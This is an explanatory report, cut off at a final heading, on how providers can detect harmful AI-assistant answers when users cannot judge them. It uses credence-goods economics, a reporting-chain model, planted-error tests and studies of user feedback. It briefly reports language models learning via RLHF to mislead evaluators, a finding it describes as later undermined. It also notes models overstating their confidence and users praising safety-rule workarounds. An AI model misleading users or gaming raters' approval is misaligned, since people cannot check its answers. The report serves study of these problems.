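# Detecting harmful AI behavior when affected users cannot judge the outputs

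## Why a lack of complaints does not show that an assistant is safe

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT about medicine, law, money and research, mostly because they do not know the answers themselves. Some answers are wrong, and some of those cause harm. The company that develops an assistant (the provider) and any organisation that uses it with its own clients or staff (the deployer) need a way to find the harmful answers after release. Waiting for users to complain takes the least effort, but a person who cannot judge an answer has no reason to object to it.

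In an invented but ordinary case, a woman on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks an assistant whether she can also take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding, but the assistant tells her in a friendly, well-organised answer that a normal dose is fine with food. She thanks it and takes the tablets. She may come to no harm, or she may have a stomach bleed three weeks later that her family puts down to her age. Either way, the provider receives no complaint, and its records show a short conversation that ends with her thanks.

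Authorities do receive reports of real cases, but only in small numbers. On 25 November 2026 the French medicines agency, ANSM, announced eight cases of adverse effects in people who had asked an AI a health question, most caused by dosing errors, according to Claereboudt (2026) in *Surdosages, erreurs médicamenteuses*. The cases go back to 2024 and include overdoses of paracetamol and of migraine medicine. The true number could be much higher, as Jonniaux (2026) points out in *L'ANSM lance une alerte après plusieurs erreurs médicales liées à l'IA*. How much higher depends on how many harmful answers go unreported.

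### Services that the buyer cannot judge

Economists have long studied services with this problem. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, whose quality buyers can inspect before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, whose quality they learn only through use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use and has to take on trust.

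Car repair is the standard example. The customer can tell afterwards whether the car runs, but not whether the repair was necessary (Chiu and Karni, 2020, *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*). Brake shoes changed too early work just as well as brake shoes changed in time, and a tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up (Emons, 1997, *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*). The result therefore does not show whether the advice was good or bad.

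One way to detect harm that users cannot see is to compare how experts and non-experts are treated. The survey *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. If the extra operations were needless, no patient could have known it from her own case. But the gap does not prove that they were, because doctors' families may differ from other people in more than medical knowledge.

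The analogy with AI is imperfect. Much of the credence-goods literature is about fraud, in which a seller knows what the customer needs and exploits her ignorance, whereas an assistant's answer can be wrong without anybody at the provider knowing. In one respect, the user of an assistant is worse off than the car owner, who at least learns whether the car starts. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish the car owner's situation from a broader class of goods whose quality is hard to judge even after purchase, such as food sold as organic. Much AI advice belongs in that class. For example, a tenant given a wrong account of her rights may not discover the error. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, give further examples, including fabricated citations and code that fails only in rare circumstances.

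Whether an assistant is a credence good depends on both the question and the person asking it. Somebody who asks when a restaurant opens will soon find out whether the answer was right. A customer who can do the diagnosis himself may have no credence problem at all, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer note of patients with a medical education. But there is direct evidence that ordinary people can face this problem. *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) found that people in an online estimation task with 1,263 participants could not verify the quality of the algorithm that advised them.

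Customers may keep buying a bad assistant, so steady sales should not be read as evidence of sound answers, any more than a lack of complaints should. In laboratory markets that Dulleck and colleagues ran with 936 participants, letting buyers recognise sellers, and so remember how each had treated them, did little to improve market efficiency, while making sellers liable for insufficient quality improved it a great deal. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar worry with a theoretical model, not tested on data, of two competing AI firms. Every user in the model notices speed and price but only some can recognise reliability, and under certain costs both firms settle on the less reliable product.

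### From a harmful answer to a report

For harm to arrive as a user's report, four things have to happen in order. The user must notice that something is wrong, connect it to the assistant, know where to report it, and submit the report. Write H for the number of harmful answers and N, C, K and S for the four steps. The expected number of reports is then

E(reports) = H × P(N) × P(C | N) × P(K | N, C) × P(S | N, C, K)

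The bar means "given that", so P(C | N) is the probability that a user connects the harm to the assistant given that she has noticed it. The third probability can't be taken from a survey showing that a fifth of all users know where to report, because users who have already traced a harm to the assistant may have looked harder than the rest for a place to report it.

In a hypothetical example, an assistant gives 10,000 harmful answers. Users notice the harm in 10% of these cases (1,000) and trace it to the assistant in half of those (500). They know where to report it in 20% of the remaining cases (100), and they file a report in 30% of those. The provider receives 30 reports, which cover 0.3% of the harmful answers.

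| Step | Assumed probability | Reports if ten percentage points higher | Reports if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | 10% | 60 | 300 |
| Connect it to the assistant | 50% | 36 | 60 |
| Know where to report | 20% | 45 | 150 |
| Submit the report | 30% | 40 | 100 |

On these numbers, noticing has the most room for improvement, followed by knowing where to report, because the lowest probabilities have the most to gain from being raised. An organisation that wants more reports will usually begin with a better form or a more prominent button, which act on the last two steps. If everyone who had traced a harm to the assistant reported it, the provider would receive 500 reports. If everyone who noticed a harm also traced it to the assistant, the number would rise to 1,000. The other 9,000 harmful answers went to people who noticed nothing, so they would not report them however good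 the form was. Improving the form first may still be sensible, since it costs less than teaching the public pharmacology, but it would be a mistake to treat the resulting count as a measure of harm.

A provider may receive no complaints even when its assistant has given many harmful answers. Suppose that users notice 10% of harmful answers, and that each harmful answer independently has a 0.3% chance of producing a report. The chance of receiving no reports from H harmful answers is then 0.997 to the power H. This is 74% for 100 harmful answers and falls to 5% only at about 1,000. A provider with no reports could therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that there were no more than about 1,000 harmful answers. If users notice 1% of harmful answers instead of 10%, that limit rises to about 10,000. Providers mostly have to guess these probabilities, whereas drug safety researchers have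 spent decades measuring the equivalent ones for drug reactions.

Equal numbers of complaints also don't mean equal amounts of harm. If an assistant's harmful answers were so blatant that every user spotted them, and the other three probabilities stayed as above, 1,000 such answers would also generate 30 reports, with a tenth of the harm. Plausible errors are the ones people miss, as Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports, and an assistant that is right often enough may lead its users to stop checking. Stein calls this learned carelessness in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay on people's tendency to trust automated systems too much. If an update halved the harmful answers in the earlier example to 5,000, but users relaxed and noticed only 2% of them, reports would fall by 90%, from 30 to 3, even though the harm had only halved.

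### When an error shows

Whether users notice an error depends a good deal on the kind of error. Some are obvious immediately, such as code that does not run or a link that leads nowhere. Users see these faults while still using the assistant, so they can easily tell where the faults came from. Complaints will include many such errors, regardless of how much of the total harm they cause.

Other errors become apparent only later, when they may be hard to trace back to the assistant. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) retells the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months, then arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3, and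 he spent three weeks in hospital. He did, in a sense, notice that something was wrong, but he blamed the neighbour. Detecting cases like this depends on an intermediary, meaning a person with relevant expertise who encounters the assistant's output through someone else. Clinicians, librarians, lawyers and benefits advisers can all be intermediaries.

When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake, but he complained that they left things out. That is progress, though an omission is harder for a lay reader to catch than a false statement because there is no sentence to doubt.

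Late errors can also surface in court. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that Scott Winters sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, in July 2026. He alleges that the chatbot's advice discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals. Small losses will rarely come to light through lawsuits, because a person must first connect the harm to the assistant's advice and must have suffered enough to make suing worthwhile.

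Some errors are never visible to the user. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether she qualifies for a disability benefit, is wrongly told that she does not, and never applies. Nobody will tell her what she missed. When users have no chance of noticing an error, the expected number of reports is zero, however many people the assistant has misled.

If the woman with the sore knee takes both drugs and bleeds, the event is an incident, because an AI system contributed to harm. If she takes both and stays well, it is a near miss, because the system almost contributed to harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) show in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that not every definition of an AI incident covers near misses. They add that mature high-risk industries collect data on near misses systematically, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Users are poorly placed to report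 near misses, since the harm that would most likely have alerted them did not happen.

### Unnoticed failures and invisible ones

Besides complaints, providers have passive telemetry, which is data recorded during ordinary use, such as ratings, retries, abandoned conversations and transcripts. Distinguishing unnoticed failures from invisible ones helps show what telemetry can add. An unnoticed failure is a wrong or harmful answer that the user does not recognise as such. An invisible failure is one after which the user gives no overt sign of a problem in the conversation, whether or not they noticed it.

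If a lawyer notices that an assistant has invented a court case but closes the window without complaining, the transcript will not show that she noticed. The provider could still find out by asking her the next day. Asking would not work with a patient who received a wrong answer about warfarin and did not notice the error. She would say she was satisfied, so someone else has to check the answer.

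Even with automated monitoring, detecting incidents still depends on people. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also argue that providers and deployers may be unable to detect some incidents with diffuse effects, so detection depends entirely on reports from the people affected. This is a problem when those people cannot judge the output.

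### Experts in the lay user's position

Professionals who use assistants in their own fields would generally notice mistakes that other users miss in short answers. A pharmacist would catch the mistake in the ibuprofen answer in seconds.

But assistants now also complete long expert tasks, such as writing a whole program or working through a pile of documents, and an expert can judge only the parts she has time to check. Suppose a job would take an engineer eight hours, and thoroughly checking the assistant's version takes six. The check would use up most of the time saved, so she will probably read the parts that look risky, run some tests and trust the rest. She knows no more about the rest than a lay user would, even though she has the skill to judge it. This makes the work a credence good in the broader sense, one whose quality takes a lot of effort to judge.

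Employers can make checking feel even less worthwhile. Axios describes research from March 2026 in which service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Skill may also fade with disuse. Stein imagines a hiring manager who lets an AI system summarise and rank hundreds of applications, reads fewer of them herself, and gradually becomes less sure what a strong candidate looks like. If this hypothetical example is right, even an expert becomes less likely to notice errors over time.

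### What eight cases can tell us

The eight French cases would be few if millions of people had asked an AI about their medicines, and many if only a few hundred had. Calculating a rate from a count of reports requires the exposure, which is the amount of use during which harm could have occurred, and the ANSM count comes without it. Dividing eight by the 0.3% from the worked example would give about 2,700 cases, but that estimate would be meaningless because the 0.3% was invented.

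The eight cases are still useful because most involve the same kind of mistake, a wrong dose. Such a pattern can amount to a signal, meaning that it is strong enough to justify an investigation but does not prove a cause. An investigator could put dosing questions to the assistants and check the answers without waiting for another case. Loupia (2026), in *L’ANSM alerte sur les conseils de l’IA pour doser les médicaments*, reports that ANSM advises the public to check every chatbot answer against the package leaflet or with a health professional. In terms of the chain, this is an attempt to raise the probability of noticing an error. It has a fair chance of working for medicines because they come with a leaflet, but a tenant or a benefits claimant would first have to find something to check the answer against.

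## Testing what users can and cannot notice

In the hypothetical case of 10,000 harmful answers, users noticed 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration. An organisation can measure the real figure for its own service with a planted-error test, and should do so before it relies on user reports. In this test, people similar to the service's users see a mix of correct answers and answers with known errors, without being told which are which. The tester records how often they accept each kind of answer, how confident they are in their judgement of each kind, and how often they object to it.

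### Running the test

Suppose a charity wants to test an assistant that tells people which benefits they can claim. The tester collects 40 questions that claimants have asked and has two experienced advisers check the assistant's answers. For each question, she prepares a correct answer and a wrong one, and each participant sees one of the two, chosen at random. Both versions answer the same questions, so a difference in how people react cannot come from the questions. Where possible, the wrong answers should be mistakes the assistant has made, because invented mistakes may be easier to spot.

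The tester should first ask participants what they would do next, because asking "Is anything wrong with this answer?" puts them on their guard. Even then, people who know they are in a study may read more carefully than a tired claimant at home. But a real claimant knows her own circumstances, which can help her catch a mistake.

An objection counts as noticing only if the participant names the fault. Someone who rejects a wrong answer because it sounds unfriendly has missed the error. To measure an objection rate of around 30% to within five percentage points, the tester needs about 320 judgements of wrong answers, and more if each participant judges several. She should give participants the correct answers before they leave, and she should never plant errors in the live service, where someone could act on them.

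### Objections to correct answers

The test has to include correct answers because people object to those too. A claimant may reject an accurate answer because it is badly written, or because it tells her she does not qualify.

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 (5%) are wrong. Users object to 30% of the wrong answers (15 objections) and 20% of the 950 right ones (190 objections). Only 15 of the 205 objections, about 7%, concern a wrong answer. The objections hardly help an analyst find errors, since 5% of the answers she read at random would be wrong anyway.

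She could not rely on objections to detect a deterioration either. If an update doubled the number of wrong answers to 100, objections would rise from 205 to 210. To have an 80% chance of detecting so small a change, she would need about 100,000 answers from before the update and as many from after it.

Nor does the 30% mean that users noticed 30% of the errors, since some of them would have objected to anything. If people who miss an error object to the answer as often as they object to right ones, the share of errors they notice is

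n = (h − f) / (1 − f)

where h is the share of wrong answers that draw an objection and f is the share of right answers that do. Here n is (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 12.5%. The formula is a fallback for studies that did not ask participants what was wrong.

### Judging medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) came close to a planted-error test in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, later published in the journal NEJM AI. They took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answer them as well. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. The researchers then ran three experiments with about 100 people each, using 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 answers by doctors.

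In the most relevant experiment, 96 participants each judged ten answers without knowing who had written them. They called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They were about as willing to follow the inaccurate AI advice (3.85 on a five-point scale) as the accurate advice (4.00).

Oddly, the doctors came last. Participants may have been judging the writing more than the medical advice. They found the doctors' answers harder to understand, and one of the published examples, on how an American football player should tape his fingers, is full of typing errors.

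The study has weaknesses. Participants only imagined being the patient, and an answer counted as inaccurate if most of the physicians' grades were "maybe" or worse, so some answers counted as inaccurate were only doubtful. The grading may also have been too harsh. In a follow-up, physicians who knew which answers came from AI marked them down for accuracy, while six others who did not know saw no significant difference between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Advisers who check answers for a planted-error test should therefore not know who wrote them.

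*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested, in a larger experiment, whether assistants help people decide what to do. The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, each received one or two of ten medical scenarios. They had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all 2024 models, and a control group used their normal methods, such as a search engine.

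Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming conditions.

These results concern users' decisions, and a bad decision does not prove that the user overlooked an error. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, so the model may have given a reasonable answer to an incomplete question.

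In the same study, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. If participants had been good at recognising correct suggestions, the second percentage would have been much higher. If everything on the final lists came from the models, participants kept about 68% of the correct suggestions and 56% of the wrong ones. These are rough estimates, because some participants will have added their own ideas.

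The table applies the formula to both studies. It counts "not valid" and dropped suggestions as rejections, although few people who drop a suggestion would complain about it.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Errors noticed | Share of rejections that concern a wrong answer, if 5% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 30% | 20% | 12.5% | 7% |
| Shekar and colleagues | 13% | 5% | 8% | 12% |
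| Bean and colleagues (rough estimate) | 44% | 32% | 18% | 7% |

In a 2024 study described in Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*, volunteers typically mistook wrong answers for right ones only 10 to 40% of the time. These numbers should not be applied to other services, because the tasks included some that anybody can check, such as putting a list in alphabetical order.

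Simulating participants with language models would be cheaper than recruiting people, but the results could mislead. When Bean and colleagues tried it, their simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients also did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

### When the assistant explains itself

Assistants usually give reasons along with an answer. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether such reasons help users catch mistakes. They asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether each of 12 photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. An image classifier gave its own verdict, which was right for ten photographs and wrong for two. Some participants saw only the verdict and the classifier's confidence,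 while others also read an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images.

| Change in accuracy compared with judging alone | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Verdict with written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the university's account of the study, gives the figures for written explanations as "about 13%" and "about 21%", but they are percentage points. Participants judging alone were right about 70% of the time, so a fall of 21 points leaves 49%, which is no better than chance, while a fall of 21 per cent would leave 55%.

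The written explanations still raised accuracy by an average of 7.7 points across all 12 pictures. An evaluator who looked only at that average would have called them a success, so a planted-error test has to report results for right and wrong answers separately. The wrong explanations seldom invented symptoms and more often applied a vague criterion to a picture that only partly fitted it. For instance, they pointed out that one half of a mole did not match the other, which a lay person could see and agree with.

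According to Columbia DBMI, physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong and its explanation convincing. But the 153 physicians had a different and much harder task, naming the disease from a list of 445. Without AI, their first guess was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen by 21 points. A better comparison is with 320 medical students, who did the same task and deferred more to the wrong advice. Expertise therefore probably helps, but we cannot tell from the experiment how much better physicians are than the public.

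In *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021), 156 people used an image classifier that was deliberately set up to give them wrong advice at one point. Their confidence in it did not fall significantly afterwards.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Users who realise they don't know the answer to a question are more likely to check the answer they are given. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether an assistant takes this caution away. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's kit, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got nearly all of these questions wrong.

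In the experiment with the most striking result, which had 310 participants, people without the assistant declined to answer 44% of the time, and people with it 3%. The other four experiments also showed a large drop, though from lower starting points:

| Experiment (no payment for accuracy) | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 17% | 1% |
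| 3 | 32% | 2% |
| 4 (advice appeared unasked) | 35% | 1% |

Experiment 2 had a low starting point, and it was the only experiment that asked participants after each question how confident they were. The researchers suspect that asking this encouraged people to guess. The same could happen in a planted-error test, so a tester who wants to measure confidence could ask only half of the participants about it.

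The assistant also made people more confident while they got more answers wrong. In experiment 2, unpaid participants' average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the assistant and 75.9 with it. Across the last three experiments, unpaid participants were right 27.5% of the time without the assistant and 9.2% with it, so some of those who had the assistant must have given up an answer they would have got right by themselves.

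This doesn't fully test whether people notice wrong answers, because there were hardly any correct AI answers for comparison. People who trusted the assistant blindly might have behaved the same way here as people who could usually tell good advice from bad, but not on film trivia. We also don't know whether people would stop declining to the same extent if the assistant were usually right.

Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from January 2026, varied whether the AI was right without telling participants. People accepted its wrong answers about 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people with more trust in technology followed faulty suggestions more often, while people who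 enjoy thinking hard rejected more of them. Testers should therefore analyze the most trusting participants separately, since they are the users least likely to report a problem.

Stronger models already do better on the film questions. In tests by Marcoccia and colleagues, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered correctly, though all three failed on the hardest question. But better models can make objections even less useful. If only 1% of the answers in the worked example were wrong and users reacted as before, they would raise 3 objections to wrong answers and 198 to right ones, so only 1.5% of objections would concern an error.

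### Legal and financial advice

There is less evidence on law. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed 288 people in the UK answers to 18 legal questions, written by either GPT-4o or lawyers. When participants did not know the source, they were slightly more willing to act on the AI's advice (7.23 versus 6.74 on a nine-point scale), and a second experiment gave a similar result. In a third, participants could tell the two sources apart more often than chance.

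Recognising an AI's style is a different skill from recognising its mistakes, and the researchers did not ask participants to find any mistakes. One of their examples suggests that this might be hard. A man asks about a ticket under "the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o accepts the name and explains what the section says about obstruction. The lawyer concludes that he probably means the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers something else. A reader who had never heard of either law would have no reason to doubt GPT-4o's answer.

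The study does offer a useful method for tests in which participants rate answers on a scale instead of accepting or rejecting them. The researchers calculated the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well people tell two categories apart, regardless of whether they tend to give high or low ratings. In a planted-error test, it would be the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 would mean participants were guessing.

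*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) compared better and worse versions of a financial adviser built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model even at the time. Sixty-four participants played investors with particular needs, discussed four shares with the adviser and then ranked the shares. The researchers measured how closely each participant's ranking agreed with one an expert had already made for that type of investor, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

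Participants' rankings agreed more with the expert's when the adviser knew the investor's preferences (0.31) than when it did not (0.11). Yet participants gave both versions similar marks for trust, usefulness and satisfaction, and rated the better one significantly higher only for the information it provided. In a second comparison, they were more eager to use an outgoing adviser than a conscientious one, even though their rankings agreed less with the expert's after talking to the outgoing one (0.12 against 0.26). The size of these gaps is uncertain because each comparison had only about 30 people. Still, the study gives a deployer good reason not to use satisfaction scores to choose between two financial assistants.

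### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training favours the kinds they rate highly. If raters miss errors, the model might learn to hide errors instead of avoiding them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this happens. They gave 35 evaluators three minutes to read a model's answer to a question about a long text and decide whether it was correct. Evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it. In a second version of the training, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The models' answers did not become more accurate. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each.

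Later work has undermined this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), that the training code had cut the texts so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model, which stood in for human raters during training, never received the texts. The assistant therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When they fixed one of the set-ups and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the effect disappeared.

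The researchers who reran the original study left out the part with human evaluators, and they accept that training on people's approval can reward misleading answers. The original study still measures how often people in a hurry accept persuasive wrong answers, but it is no longer good evidence that ordinary training makes assistants more misleading.

### What helps users notice

Links to sources help only the users who read them. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues had a reference text and were paid more for correct judgements, yet they accepted at least 41% of the wrong answers. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which most people could not read in three minutes. A link to the exact paragraph would probably work better than a link to a forty-page leaflet, though these experiments did not compare the two. Web search did not solve the problem either.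 In the study by Bean and colleagues, Command R+ searched before answering, and its users did no better than the others.

The evidence for stated uncertainty is better. In experiments described by UC Irvine (2025), users became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the wording reflected how confident the model was. Longer explanations made users more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. People normally pick up doubt from a frown or a pause, as Danny Oppenheimer points out in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, but an assistant gives few such cues.

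A model's confidence may also be wrong. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that five models overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. A provider can correct for a model that is always overconfident by the same amount. But if a model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, no change of wording will help users tell them apart.

Users can provide a second opinion themselves. In the skin experiment, people did worse on the pictures the AI got wrong if they saw its answer before choosing their own, and this was true of physicians too. Asking people to commit to an answer first takes little effort, but it only makes sense when they have some idea of the answer, which the woman with the sore knee did not.

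Users could also check an answer by asking again or asking another assistant. Two participants in the study by Bean and colleagues described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. The assistant told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. If either participant had seen both replies, they would easily have noticed the contradiction. But two assistants can make the same mistake, and their agreement would then falsely reassure the user.

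Giving people a reason to be careful helps a little. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid people ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one, people consulted the assistant less. Accuracy among those with access to the assistant rose from 11% to 16% in one experiment and from 7% to 14% in another, still well below the roughly 27% that people achieved without it.

A deployer can test any of these aids by adding it for half of the participants in a planted-error test. The comparison should include reactions to right answers as well as wrong ones, because an aid can make users object more often without helping them notice more errors. Suppose a prominent warning that "AI can make mistakes" raised objections to wrong answers from 30% to 43%, but also raised objections to right answers from 20% to 35%. Users would be noticing about 12% of errors, the same as without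 the warning.

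## Reading ratings, complaints and behaviour in usage logs

A planted-error test takes weeks to set up, whereas usage logs build up without extra work. The logs contain explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and implicit feedback, such as a correction or a sudden exit, from which an analyst has to infer what the user thought. Both kinds of feedback reflect the user's opinion of the answer, and a user who cannot judge the answer may be satisfied with a bad one.

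### Who presses the thumbs

Very few people rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the answers, or 0.6%. They rated answers in about 2% of conversations.

People who rate also differ from people who don't. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) starts from the assumption that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4.6. If s is the share of users who are satisfied and k is this ratio, the share of ratings that are negative is

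d = k(1 − s) / (s + k(1 − s))

If 90% of users are satisfied and dissatisfied users are 2.5 times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating, 22% of ratings will be negative. That share falls to 13% if they are 1.4 times as likely, and rises to 34% if they are 4.6 times as likely. Moving the rating buttons could change this ratio enough to more than double the share of negative ratings, even if users were as satisfied as before.

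A statistician who knows the ratio can correct for this, but the correction only improves the estimate of satisfaction. The woman who was told she could take ibuprofen with warfarin was satisfied, so she would have given the answer a thumbs-up if the provider had persuaded every user to rate every answer.

Ratings can also be wrong in the other direction. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a fact-check of 50 conversations. Nine of the 12 responses that made factual claims contained at least one error. Two users picked the option with the most mistakes, and another dismissed factually correct replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda. By contrast, an expert on Italian comics kept testing the model and eventually caught it inventing something.

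Praise may point to a harmful answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that, in conversations from a website where people compare models, many prompts that led to praise were attempts to get round a model's safety rules. The users were pleased because the model had complied.

### Corrections, rephrasing and retries

Liu and colleagues sort negative feedback in conversations into four types: the user rephrases the request, says that the answer is wrong, says what is wrong with it, or asks for missing information. Corrections that name the fault are the most useful to an analyst, but lay users can write them only about things they know. The woman with the sore knee could have objected if the assistant had forgotten that she takes warfarin, but she could not have corrected its errors about pharmacology.

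Users who rephrase a question or ask for clarification mostly do so because the answer was unclear or off the point. A retry, in which the user asks for a new answer to the same question, is harder to interpret because the user may distrust the first answer or just want another option. But a retry gives the analyst two answers to check for contradictions, regardless of what the user thought of them.

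Long conversations are also a sign of trouble. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) collected ChatGPT conversations from 26 students, who noted what they had wanted and whether they got it. Students reported failure in 30.0% of the conversations with follow-up messages and 12.0% of those without. Their average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, even though they reported failure in 23.1% of all conversations. The researchers counted a failure only when the student's note or rating indicated one, so these figures exclude errors the students missed. The students also chose which conversations to submit.

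An analyst with millions of conversations needs software to find the feedback in them. Liu and colleagues labelled by hand every user message after the first in 109 conversations, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, do the same. The model found 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained feedback.

Nam and colleagues instead used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to detect emotion in messages. It classified about 8% of messages as positive or negative in tone, 13 times as many as had ratings, and its labels matched human labels in 75% of the cases the researchers checked. At first it often classified pasted error messages as angry, so the researchers had to remove those.

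Newer models should be better at spotting feedback that users express, but some dissatisfied users write nothing that reveals their dissatisfaction. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 conversations in which the users themselves had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them, and tested whether a program could identify dissatisfied users from their next message. The score was the average precision as an analyst works down a list ranked by suspicion. A random ranking would score 17.8%, the share of messages that followed an unsatisfying answer. The best methods scored about 33%, and GPT-5.1, a far more capable model than those used in the earlier studies, scored about 26%. One dissatisfied user wrote only "SHORTER". The data set is small, so the exact scores may not hold elsewhere, but many of these users evidently noticed a problem without showing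 it.

Complaints are worth reading when users say what is wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise answers that had drawn complaints in real conversations, with and without access to the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. For the cases in which only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, an automated judge, a language model that grades answers, compared the two revisions. It preferred the fixed one only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

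These percentages are rough because the researchers' automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with human checks on the real conversations. The researchers also had to discard about half of the complaints beforehand because they concerned personal taste, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan.

### Leaving and coming back

Abandoned conversations are the most common signal and one of the least informative, because a user may leave after getting what she needs or after spotting an error, such as an invented court case. A sudden rise in abandonment after an update may be worth investigating, but a single case means little. If an update made the assistant's advice on drug interactions worse without making it sound worse, abandonment would probably not change.

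Sometimes a user returns and reports what happened: "The pharmacist says I should never have taken these together." Such messages are valuable because the user has since learned something she could not have known when she asked. They are also rare, because she gains nothing by returning to report it. If she does so in a new conversation, an analyst who reads conversations one at a time will not see the answer she is complaining about.

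### How many failures leave no trace?

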